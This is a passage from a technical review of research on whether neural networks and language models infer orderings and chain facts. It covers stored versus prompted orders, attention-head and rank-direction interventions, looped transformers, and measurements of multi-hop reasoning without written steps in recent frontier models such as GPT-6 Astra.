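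| Test | Rank line | Step-by-step chaining | Match-and-copy | End-item rule | Failed reversal | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by distance | Rises | Falls | High for neighbours, then drops | Rises from distance 2 | Chance wherever a reversal is needed | Rises with the real-world gap |
| Interior pairs | Above chance, best far apart | Above chance, best close together | Chance | Chance | Chance if a reversal is needed | Right where the real order agrees |
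| Taught neighbours with the names swapped | Right if a name scores the same in both places | Right if facts can be read backwards | Right if the prompt has both versions | Right only with an end item | Chance | Right where the real order agrees |
| Orders that contradict world knowledge | Matches the order in the weights | Matches the facts supplied | Matches the prompt for neighbours only | No effect | No effect | Below chance |

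Pairs that include neither end item separate a rank line from the end-item rule, and neighbouring items presented in swapped order isolate the failure to reverse. Chaining and copying are harder to separate because both do best on neighbours, so a fair comparison between them has to start with items two places apart.

### Two strategies written as algorithms

Russin and colleagues ran the same kinds of test on small transformers, people and large language models. They compared two strategies, which they call geometric and algebraic.

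The geometric strategy scores every item in advance. It gives any one item a score of zero, then adds one for each step up the order from that item and subtracts one for each step down. Answering a later question takes one comparison of two scores.

The algebraic strategy stores nothing. If the two items being compared are neighbours, it reads the answer from the fact about them. Otherwise, it starts at one item, picks a direction at random and moves from neighbour to neighbour. If it reaches the other item, the direction of the walk gives the answer. If it reaches an end of the order first, the other item must lie on the opposite side of the starting item.

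To predict errors, the researchers add noise to the comparison of scores, so that accuracy at distance d is Φ(d/3), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They limit the algebraic strategy to a random number of steps, from one to five, and it guesses if the steps run out. The first two rows below give the resulting predictions for nine items, when no question includes the first or last item. The third row gives predictions for a model that copies the listed pairs and guesses the rest.

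| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 63% | 75% | 84% | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| Algebraic | 100% | 85% | 83% | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Copy neighbours, guess the rest | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Beyond distance 2, the algebraic strategy's performance declines only slowly, because half of its walks start in the wrong direction and those reach an end sooner when the two items are far apart. The average walk takes (n − 1 + d)/4 steps, which is 2.5 steps at distance 2 and 3.5 at distance 6.

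Scoring an order takes a lot of work, but only once, while walking takes some work on every question. So scoring should be the better strategy when the same few orders keep coming up. Russin and colleagues tested this by pretraining networks on 100 orders of the same items, some far more frequent than others. When a few orders dominated, the networks did well on those and badly on new orders in the prompt. When all the orders were about equally common, the reverse was true. Over a fairly wide range in between, the same networks did well at both.

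### Stored orders and prompted orders

In pretraining, the small four-layer transformers saw shuffled facts about nine items and learned to work through those facts in writing before answering. Russin and colleagues then finetuned them on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order of seven items. The networks answered questions about that order immediately and did better on distant pairs than on closer ones. When the prompt gave a new order, they did worse on distant pairs and needed more written steps for them.

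The second result comes partly from the training, because the networks had learned from demonstrations of exactly this walk. The researchers tried three other kinds of demonstration, and two gave the same result. In the third, the networks wrote the conclusion reached so far at each step ("Ann is older than Cal", then "Ann is older than Dee"), and distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps than close ones. So whether reasoning in steps produces a reverse distance effect depends on what the steps contain.

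The 40 human participants judged which everyday objects some aliens preferred. They answered 100 training questions with feedback, 40 test questions about the learned order, and 40 about new orders shown on screen. Accuracy rose with distance for the learned order and fell with distance for the new ones, but only 22 people showed both patterns. Response times are the better evidence. For new objects, they rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to 15 seconds for the most distant pair, and 39 of the 40 people showed a rise with distance. For learned objects, they stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds.

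The 22 language models had 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test stored orders, the researchers asked about the five real rankings from their test of prior knowledge, but with no facts in the prompt. To test prompted orders, they listed shuffled comparisons of the heights of people with common first names, or of the populations of invented cities. Four models did no better than chance on the real rankings, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. When answering immediately, 15 of the other 18 models showed a distance effect on stored orders and a reverse distance effect on prompted orders.

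Both halves of this pattern have a weakness. The stored orders came from pretraining text that is full of actual populations and weights, so the models may have compared stored values. Their success doesn't show that they can build an order from separate comparisons. The researchers had also spaced the items so that Qwen3-32B, in a pilot, would be near chance on neighbours and near perfect at distance 6, which made some distance effect likely, at least in that model.

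The weakness on the prompted side is that the slope of accuracy was measured over distances 1 to 6, which includes neighbours. In the table above, accuracy falls by about 4 percentage points per step for the algebraic strategy and by about 7 for the model that copies neighbours and guesses the rest. A negative slope therefore can't distinguish latent chaining from match-and-copy.

The results with written reasoning are more informative. Russin and colleagues cut the models' reasoning off at various lengths and recorded how many tokens the models needed at each distance to reach 90% of their best accuracy for that distance. In 18 of 19 models, prompted orders took more tokens than stored ones, and the number grew with distance. Copying doesn't predict that growth. This is good evidence that the models chain when they write out their reasoning, though the evidence that they do so when answering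 at once is much weaker.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

If a model has both strategies, they should give different answers when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned. Russin and colleagues pretrained ten networks on trials where one order came up a fifth of the time, then put the reverse of that order in the prompt. Without written steps, the networks scored below 50% on non-neighbouring pairs at every distance, so they were answering from the stored order. With up to eight steps they recovered, and distant pairs took longest. Networks that had seen only one order in pretraining did not recover, however many steps they wrote.

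Large models also recovered when given up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Their accuracy on reversed real-world orders rose by at least ten percentage points in 89 of the 110 combinations of model and ranking.

The human experiment with animals' weights shows how the two strategies mix. Of its 99 participants, those who saw true statements typically took 1.9 seconds and did better on distant pairs, while those who saw a shuffled order took 10.3 seconds and did worse on them.

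In the shuffled group, the correct answer happened to agree with reality for half of the questions. At distances 2 to 6, people got 83–87% of these questions right, but only 56–61% of the questions where the correct answer contradicted reality. Chaining alone would make the two figures equal, and prior knowledge alone would put the second well below 50%. These people seem to have chained the comparisons while their knowledge of animals interfered.

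### Disabling one strategy at a time

Behaviour alone cannot rule out other explanations, so Russin and colleagues also changed the networks' internal states. At each layer, they found the direction in an item's internal state that best tracked its rank in the familiar order. They could then multiply every item's position along this direction by a chosen number, where 0 erases the rank and −1 inverts it.

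To disable the other strategy, the researchers looked for attention heads that attended to the relevant facts in the prompt while the model reasoned. They replaced the output of these context-reading heads with its average, which removes any information specific to the question.

| Change | Small transformers | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the rank direction | Stored order suffers, reasoning from the prompt largely intact | The same |
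| Invert the rank direction | Answers fall below chance and the distance effect reverses | Answers don't fall below chance |
| Write an unrelated order along it | Answers shift towards the new order | Answers shift only slightly |
| Disable context-reading heads | Reasoning from the prompt suffers, stored order intact | Much the same |

This is the causal test that the evidence for a rank line from Geerts and colleagues and Singh lacked.

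Inversion is the most demanding of these tests. If a network answers by comparing positions on a line, reversing the line should reverse its answers. The small transformers passed this test. Qwen3-32B's immediate answers depend on the rank direction, but the model may also store the same information elsewhere or use the direction in a more complicated way.

The attention heads were harder to separate cleanly. The researchers disabled 2 of 32 heads in the small networks and 32 of 4,096 in Qwen3-32B. Disabling 16 heads in Qwen3-32B hurt reasoning on only one of three rankings. In the small networks from the distance experiment, disabling two random heads did about as much damage as disabling the context-reading heads.

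Some evidence suggests that the strategies also compete during learning. In one set of runs, researchers finetuned small networks on a fixed order while letting them see the facts and reason about them. Nine out of ten did worse on untaught pairs, including interior pairs, than when they were finetuned without reasoning. Disabling the context-reading heads during finetuning improved the networks' knowledge of the order. The researchers compare this with an earlier study in which people who took midazolam, a drug that briefly impairs explicit memory, did better on new pairs afterwards. That study had only 11 people per drug, and reasoning did not consistently worsen the networks' performance when the researchers varied the finetuning settings.

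### One pair that breaks the order

Cheng and Lippl's exception task is another test, and it requires no access to the network's internals. In its main version, a model learns the neighbouring pairs of nine items, A to I, plus the exception that F ranks above D, so D, E and F form a loop.

The next table gives the scores the theory predicts for a network that fits every taught pair exactly. As before, α measures how far the network treats a pair as a unit instead of two separate items. The scores of F, G, H and I are those of D, C, B and A with the opposite sign. A positive output is correct for both untaught pairs in the last two columns.

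| α | A | B | C | D | E | A–C | C–G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 1.96 | 1.17 | 0.50 | −0.12 | 0 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.04 |

Training favours small scores, which pushes the scores of the group before the loop and the group after it towards zero. The loop in the middle prevents this, because the network would have to memorise larger corrections there. As α rises, memorising gets easier and the two groups' scores move closer together. Eventually C's score drops below G's, while A's stays safely above C's.

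Anything that weakens memory, such as a stronger penalty on large weights, should also damage the two ordinary facts, D above E and E above F, before it damages the exception. Within the loop the scores run backwards, with F above E and E above D. They therefore support the exception, while only memory keeps the ordinary facts right.

Cheng and Lippl checked these predictions in the same four pretrained models as before, using poker hands as well as sports teams. Across models and materials, accuracy was lower on the two ordinary facts than on the exception, and only accuracy on the ordinary facts fell below chance. The models reliably ordered untaught pairs on one side of the loop, but their accuracy on pairs across the loop ranged from high to well under 50%. When the researchers trained only the final readout of Qwen3.5-4B, a stronger weight penalty lowered accuracy on both C–G and A–C,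 but only C–G fell below chance. The theory also predicts that extra items outside the loop do more harm than extra items inside it, and this held under full finetuning.

Accuracy consistently below 50% on this test is hard to explain without something like stored scores. Guessing would average 50%, chaining would never place G above C, and the end-item rule doesn't apply because neither item is at an end.

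The agreement is least surprising for the readout experiments, because training a readout with a weight penalty is nearly the same calculation as the theory. A lower LoRA rank often improved performance, so rank again did not act like a weight penalty.

### Why do small networks succeed where large models fail?

Some pretrained language models do learn an order from neighbouring pairs, so success can't depend simply on whether the model is a small network or a language model. The next table compares the studies' designs. No paper makes this comparison, so the conclusions drawn from it are inferences across studies that also differ in other ways.

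| Study | Both orders of each pair taught? | What could change | Items | Result on untaught questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geerts and colleagues | Apparently | All weights, from a random start | Unfamiliar images | Above chance at every distance |
| Singh | Yes | All weights, from a random start | Arbitrary tokens | At ceiling at the best point |
| Russin and colleagues, small networks | Yes | All weights, after practice on ordering problems | Arbitrary tokens | Better with distance |
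| Cheng and Lippl, full finetuning | Yes | All weights of 1–2 billion-parameter models | Real and invented teams, poker hands | Mostly above chance, interior pairs included |
| Cheng and Lippl, readout only | Yes | The final readout | The same | Strong |
| Cheng and Lippl, LoRA | Yes | A low-rank correction | The same | Weaker, mostly above chance |
| Han and McClelland | No | A low-rank correction to 67–70 billion-parameter models | Famous people | Chance on swapped neighbours, intermediate on chained questions |

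The first column separates the results most clearly. An example shows how much it could matter if a network gives each name separate scores for appearing first and second in a sentence. Suppose the network calls "X is better than Y" true if X's first-position score is higher than Y's second-position score. In the Chain Rank Task, with people A to E, the learning sentences might always put A, C and E first and B and D second. The smallest scores that fit are then 2, 0 and −2 for A, C and E in first position, and 1 and −1 for B and D in second position. All other scores stay at zero because training never changes them.

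These scores put all five people in the right order on one scale, but the network does no better than chance whenever the two relevant scores are equal, as in "B is better than A", where both are zero.

| Type of question | Calculated accuracy | Han and McClelland's models |
|---|---|---|
| Learned sentence | 100% | At ceiling |
| Neighbours with the names swapped | 50% | Chance |
| Two facts | 83% | Intermediate |
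| Three facts | 75% | Intermediate |
| Four facts | 100% | Notably higher |
| All forty questions | 80% | 79% aligned, 73% unaligned |

So the large models may have learned an order much as the small networks did, but the questions may have put names in positions where those names had no useful score.

The end-item shortcut fits the published averages about as well as separate scores do. The two explanations make different predictions for Einstein and Presley, the only interior pair. If the models use the shortcut, they should favour Einstein even where the taught chain ranks Presley higher, whereas with separate scores their answers should match the chain. Reporting accuracy by pair, instead of by the number of facts, would help to decide between the explanations.

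The number of trainable parameters seems to matter less, since Cheng and Lippl got good results by training only the readout. LoRA's weaker results may come from its shorter training. An order of nine items yields only 16 training questions, so the LoRA runs may have made about ten weight updates, compared with a hundred for full finetuning. When Cheng and Lippl varied only LoRA's rank, intermediate ranks of 16 or 32 tended to work best, and no rank produced systematic errors on an order without exceptions. Too little training can't explain Han and McClelland's result, since all their finetuned models learned every sentence.

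Familiarity is the only one of the three factors that a study varies on its own. Cheng and Lippl taught the same kinds of poker hands in their true order and in reverse. The models usually did better on the true order (the smallest Llama was an exception), but they generally beat chance on both. They also succeeded with both real and invented baseball teams. Familiar names can therefore lower accuracy without preventing the inference. Unfamiliar items do not guarantee success either. Shaki and colleagues used new tokens, and their models were barely above chance at short distances.

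No study varies only whether training includes both orders of each pair. An experiment that does so would take little compute. It would use rankings of at least seven invented names, with each pair stated in one order or both. It would compare full finetuning with LoRA for the same number of updates and score interior pairs separately. If the failure to reverse comparisons is the main obstacle, adding the second order should help a great deal under either method. If LoRA is the obstacle, models trained with it should still fail on interior pairs after seeing both orders.

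Size would remain an open question. Cheng and Lippl's largest model had 4 billion parameters, and they fully finetuned only the two smallest.

### Was the knowledge linear before finetuning?

The failure may also depend on what the model knew before finetuning. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge that is linear before fine-tuning generalizes after it*, asked why models can build on some known facts and not on others. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned each continent an arbitrary animal as its emblem. They finetuned the model on the emblems of some places, such as a crab for Italy, and then asked about places they had left out. A model that builds on its knowledge of continents should answer that Munich's emblem is also a crab.

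Before finetuning, they measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the continent from the model's internal state for the place name. Across 70 relations, this accuracy strongly predicted how well the new labels carried over, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the names were in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples. The models' mistakes were also consistent with this result, since a wrong animal often belonged to one of the continents that the classifier had ranked highest for that place.

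This can't fully explain the puzzle, because an invented order of invented teams isn't in the pretrained model in any form, and Singh's networks started from random weights. Mehri and Schütze also don't test transitive inference, which they distinguish from the kind of generalisation they study because its conclusions follow necessarily from the facts. Their test items never appear in finetuning, whereas in transitive inference every person in an untaught comparison has appeared in a taught one. They fully finetuned all their models, so their results provide little evidence about LoRA. Even a strong correlation across relations doesn't show that linear structure causes the success.

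A narrower version of the idea is more promising. A readout can give each name a score even if the model doesn't already represent their order, but it must be able to distinguish which name is in which place. Cheng and Lippl's readout-only models could evidently do this for teams and poker hands. For the Chain Rank Task, the model would also have to represent Kennedy in much the same way in first and second place, so that a score learned in one place works in the other. A researcher could check this before any finetuning by training a linear classifier to recognise names in first place and testing it on the same names in second place. If linear structure is what matters, the models and names that pass this check should be the ones that later get the swapped sentences right.

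## What makes chaining work, and do newer models still fail?

Models chain facts most reliably when they can write down the middle step. Training on the conclusions helps, and running the same layers more than once can help, but neither has fully solved the problem. Newer models chain familiar facts far better than GPT-4 did, even without writing down the middle step. No published test appears to show whether they can chain comparisons learned through finetuning.

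### Writing the steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, it replaces one latent inference with several single look-ups, each starting from a name in the text. Balesni and colleagues taught models facts about invented couples, and the models failed to combine those facts only when they had to answer immediately.

Writing out the facts may also avoid part of the reversal problem. In the Chain Rank Task, a model might learn that Lincoln is better than Einstein and that Kennedy is worse than Einstein. Both sentences start with someone named in the question "Is Lincoln better than Kennedy?", so the model can recall both and write them down. It still has to reverse the fact about Kennedy, but models reverse statements much better when the statements are in their context. Einstein and Presley would be harder to compare. Kennedy ranks between them, but both sentences that link them start with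 his name, which isn't in the question.

Written steps can also become too long. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) studied this in *Boule or Baguette?* using a one-layer transformer. They arranged symbols in B separate chains of D symbols each and asked whether one symbol leads to another. They trained the network on pairs up to a certain distance apart and tested it on more distant pairs. One version answered immediately, while the other first listed all the symbols in one of the two chains. The next table shows how the results varied with the network's width H, the number of values in each internal state.

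| | Immediate answer | List first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on distant pairs as the number of chains grows | Falls as 1/B² | Stays level |
| Longest chains the network can learn | Proportional to H | Proportional to √H |
| Largest number of chains it can learn | Proportional to H² | Proportional to H² |

Writing a list of symbols before answering helped when there were many chains, because checking whether a symbol is in a list works the same way for near and distant pairs. But answering immediately worked better when the chains were long. Doubling the width let the version that answered immediately learn chains twice as long, compared with about 1.4 times as long for the version that wrote lists. Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to dilution, meaning that the one symbol that matters gets harder to pick out as the list grows.

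The task is easier than transitive inference as this report defines it, because every false statement paired symbols from different chains. A network could score perfectly by learning which symbols belong together, without learning their order, and would accept "Cal is older than Ann" as readily as "Ann is older than Cal". The comparison also favours the lists, because each list in the training data contains a whole chain, while the other version's training examples contain only pairs of nearby symbols.

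Tong and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, which they finetuned to judge statements in formal logic. Some models answered immediately and others wrote a proof first. All were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs. Writing a proof generally helped on varied statements that took few steps, but hurt on narrow families of statements that took many. On one such family, based on the pigeonhole principle, the 7-billion-parameter model did up to 50 percentage points better without a proof. One major reason was that models often failed to finish long proofs.

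These models learned to imitate fixed proofs, but developers usually train current reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so newer models may not fail in the same way. A two-hop comparison also takes only two written steps, far too few for this problem to matter.

### Adding the conclusions to the training data

A developer can also have a model work out what follows from the facts in its training data, then train it on those inferences. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old. They compared ordinary finetuning with putting the training documents in the prompt and with finetuning on a training set that included the added inferences.

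To enlarge the set, they prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the full set of documents and asked it to work out what followed from each one combined with the rest.

| Test | Training material | Ordinary finetuning | Facts in the prompt | Finetuning with added inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a fictional celebrity from a description | 3,600 examples | Near zero | Near ceiling | Similarly high |
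| Reversing invented comparisons | 100 comparisons, ten examples of each | Weakest | Somewhat better | Much better |
| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of statements | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Reversals and deductions in an invented hierarchy | 2,200 short articles about 110 categories | Some success, including on reversals | Better | Often better than the prompt |

The near-zero score on celebrities is below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names in each question. The finetuned model always chose names that it had learned to produce during training, and the right answers were not among them. So the score reflects a bias toward those names as well as a failure to reverse the relation.

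The comparisons were statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. The comparisons did not form chains, so this part of the experiment tested only reversal.

The syllogisms test chaining by applying transitivity to categories. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. However, both statements appeared in the same training example, which makes them easier to combine. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that ordinary finetuning succeeded partly because of word associations that happen to give the right answer for certain syllogisms.

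The invented hierarchy is a harder test because its facts were spread over many articles. In that test, even putting facts in the prompt helped little with categories when the training set had only one fact about them.

If the new training set includes the inference that Ann is older than Cal, the model can answer whether Ann is older than Cal by recall. It made the inference before finetuning, when it had the facts in its prompt. This is useful to a developer who wants right answers, but a high score no longer shows that finetuning on separate facts leads to inference. Any mistakes the model makes in these inferences also become training data.

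The number of conclusions also grows quickly. An order of seven people has 15 untaught pairs, and an order of 100 has 4,851. Adding only the reversed sentences would take six sentences for the order of seven and 99 for the order of 100, which may be enough if reversal is the main obstacle.

### Running the same layers more than once

An ordinary transformer needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers to use it in the second step, and forming these copies takes a lot of training. Yao, Du and colleagues found in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that the required training data grows exponentially with the number of hops, while the required number of layers grows linearly.

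A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly:

H⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = f(H⁽ᵏ⁾),

where H⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after k passes and f stands for the whole stack of layers. On each pass, the network can look up any fact stored in those layers.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on bridge-entity questions with 40,000 invented facts. Like Wang and colleagues, they left 5% of the facts out of all combined training questions. A four-layer network that used its layers once never learned to combine the left-out facts. When it used them twice, it learned to after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and when it used them four times, after about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computation as the four-layer network using its layers twice, found the right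 bridge entity but never the answer. The benefit therefore came from reusing the layers, not from extra computation.

Kohli and colleagues also found that extra passes at test time let the network answer questions with more hops than it had seen in training. But too many passes made the answers worse, which limited how many hops it could handle.

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *DiscoLoop*. They created two separate sets of 500 entities and taught a looped network all the facts about both, but trained it on questions that combined facts about only one set. With two passes, the network got 71.1% of new combined questions right for that set, but only 8.3% for the other.

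After the first pass, the network gave the right bridge entity a probability of almost 1 for both sets. But its internal state at that point did not closely resemble the embedding that the layers receive when the bridge's name appears in the input. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated.

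To correct this, Fu and colleagues mixed in the embedding of the likeliest entity between the two passes, without any further training:

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × embedding.

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the unpractised set rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α ≈ 0.5, it approached 100% on both sets. These results are some of the best evidence that the form of the bridge matters, because the network already had the right entity and could use the layers that stored the next fact. Writing the name down makes a similar correction. Fu and colleagues later built the mixing step into a new design, which reached near-perfect accuracy with much less training.

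Two differences may explain why plain looping did so much better for Kohli and colleagues than for Fu and colleagues. In Kohli's experiment, the left-out facts were mostly about entities that appeared in other combined questions, so the network had already been trained to use those entities as bridges. It was also trained on about seven combined questions for each practised fact, compared with two in Fu's experiment.

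### Facts added after training

Finetuning usually adds facts to a model that has already finished its main training. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* tested this case in a network that reuses its layers and had already learned to answer combined questions. The researchers finetuned it on 2,000 new facts about entities it knew, together with 8,000 of the old facts and the combined questions that depended on them.

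Whether the network could combine a new fact with one it already knew depended on the new fact's place in the chain. For example, if it already knows Mrs Holt's birth year and has just learned that she is Ann's teacher, it can immediately say when Ann's teacher was born. But if the birth year is the new fact, the network identifies Mrs Holt as the teacher and still fails to give the year. To use new facts in this second position, it needed either another long period of training or many more questions that combined them with other facts.

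Zhang and colleagues found the same asymmetry in an ordinary transformer, so reusing layers doesn't by itself remove it.

All these experiments used bridge entities, so they bear on comparisons only if the model really chains them.

### Looping over facts in the prompt

In the looped-model experiment closest to chained comparisons, Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained a small network to say whether a path leads from one point in a graph to another. The graph's links were supplied with the question. A comparison can be checked the same way, with each "older than" fact as a link. The network trained on paths of up to five links. When it ran at least as many passes as there were links, it solved paths of up to eight links but fell to chance at ten. A transformer with a fixed number of layers got 77% right at six links and was at chance from eight.

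The design helped the looped network a lot by letting each point exchange information only with its direct neighbours. The network never had to find the relevant fact, and each pass moved information along exactly one link.

Chen also tested the network on shuffled sentences about family relations, mixed with irrelevant ones, so it had to find the links itself. Accuracy on chains of five relations rose from 69.8% with one pass to 81.7% with twelve, but accuracy on chains of nine was close to chance. An ordinary transformer with about four times as many parameters did about as well, so on text, looping reduced the number of parameters needed but didn't clearly improve inference.

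### Familiar facts across model generations

Large models have also improved at latent reasoning without any special training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt built questions from facts that models already know. Most started with a number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death. The number then selected an element, a US state or the winner of an award in a certain year, and further steps could ask for the state's motto or the winner's birth year.

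He left out descriptions that models probably recognise at once, such as "the 17th US president", because resolving them hardly counts as a separate step. The next table compares his three-hop and two-hop scores and gives the results with filler in brackets.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% (31%) | 5% (7%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% (60%) | 18% (34%) |

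On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. If each extra hop carried a fixed risk of error, Gemini's accuracy, which had fallen from 60% to 34%, would have been about 19% at four hops. Its actual score was lower, which suggests that the models were also running out of capacity for further steps. However, the longer questions used different combinations of facts, which may have been harder.

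Progress was also uneven, with Claude Opus 4.5 doing worse than the older Opus 4. When Greenblatt chose better-known facts, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. A single score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model chains facts in general.

Another of Greenblatt's tests compares look-ups that can happen in parallel with look-ups that must happen in sequence. When asked to add two numerical facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Opus 4.5 85.7%. Naming the element whose atomic number equals such a sum requires one more look-up, which can only happen after the addition. On that task, the models scored 36.0% and 7.3%.

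Comparing two people's ages requires the same parallel look-ups as adding them, so newer models should be fairly good at it for people whose ages they can reliably recall, although Greenblatt didn't test comparisons.

### GPT-6 Astra

Tests from September 2026 show a much larger jump. In a post that month, Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts that he mostly made up himself. He told the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

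One question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. Belgrade's airport is named after the inventor. Other versions described Belgrade as a capital on the Danube, then described the Danube as the river through Ulm, and finally described Ulm as the city where Einstein was born. In the table, each look-up counts as a step, and so does counting the letters.

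| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops and Sol two or three. Astra was never worse than Sol on any of the 24 prompts, but the test was small and informal. He ran each prompt 20 or 50 times, which shows how reliably a model answers that prompt but not how it would do on others. He also chose these prompts because they showed Astra's limits and Sol did badly on them.

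*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a larger set of 1,000 look-up questions with up to ten hops. Without written reasoning, Astra answered all of them correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly. The post doesn't specify whether the facts were in the prompt. If they were, the result shows that Astra can follow long chains of facts it can read, which is easier than chaining facts from memory.

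The improvement extends beyond look-ups. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured tasks by how long they take a person, and estimated the length at which a model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes, and the figure for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The estimate for Astra, 15 to 40 minutes, is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on many of the tests, so the researchers had to assume it would fail a set of hypothetical longer tasks.

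Subramani suspects that Astra reuses its layers, which would give it several chances to retrieve facts. The Information, a news site, reported that it does, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of computation in its current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks Astra very likely uses some form of looping. He also points out that Pachocki's statement would fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers, and he credits most of Astra's progress to better training and data. The experiments on small networks make Subramani's explanation plausible, but they can't show what happened in Astra. Researchers could test the explanation more directly with open models such as Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, by finetuning it and an ordinary model of similar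 size on the same new facts.

### Finetuned comparisons remain untested in recent frontier models

None of these tests involved teaching Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-6 Astra new facts or having them chain comparisons. Better scores on familiar facts could come from better reasoning, wider exposure to those facts during pretraining, or both.

The evidence on finetuned facts comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, or from much smaller ones, such as those that Cheng and Lippl tested. One likely reason is that outside researchers can finetune a closed model only if its developer offers that service.
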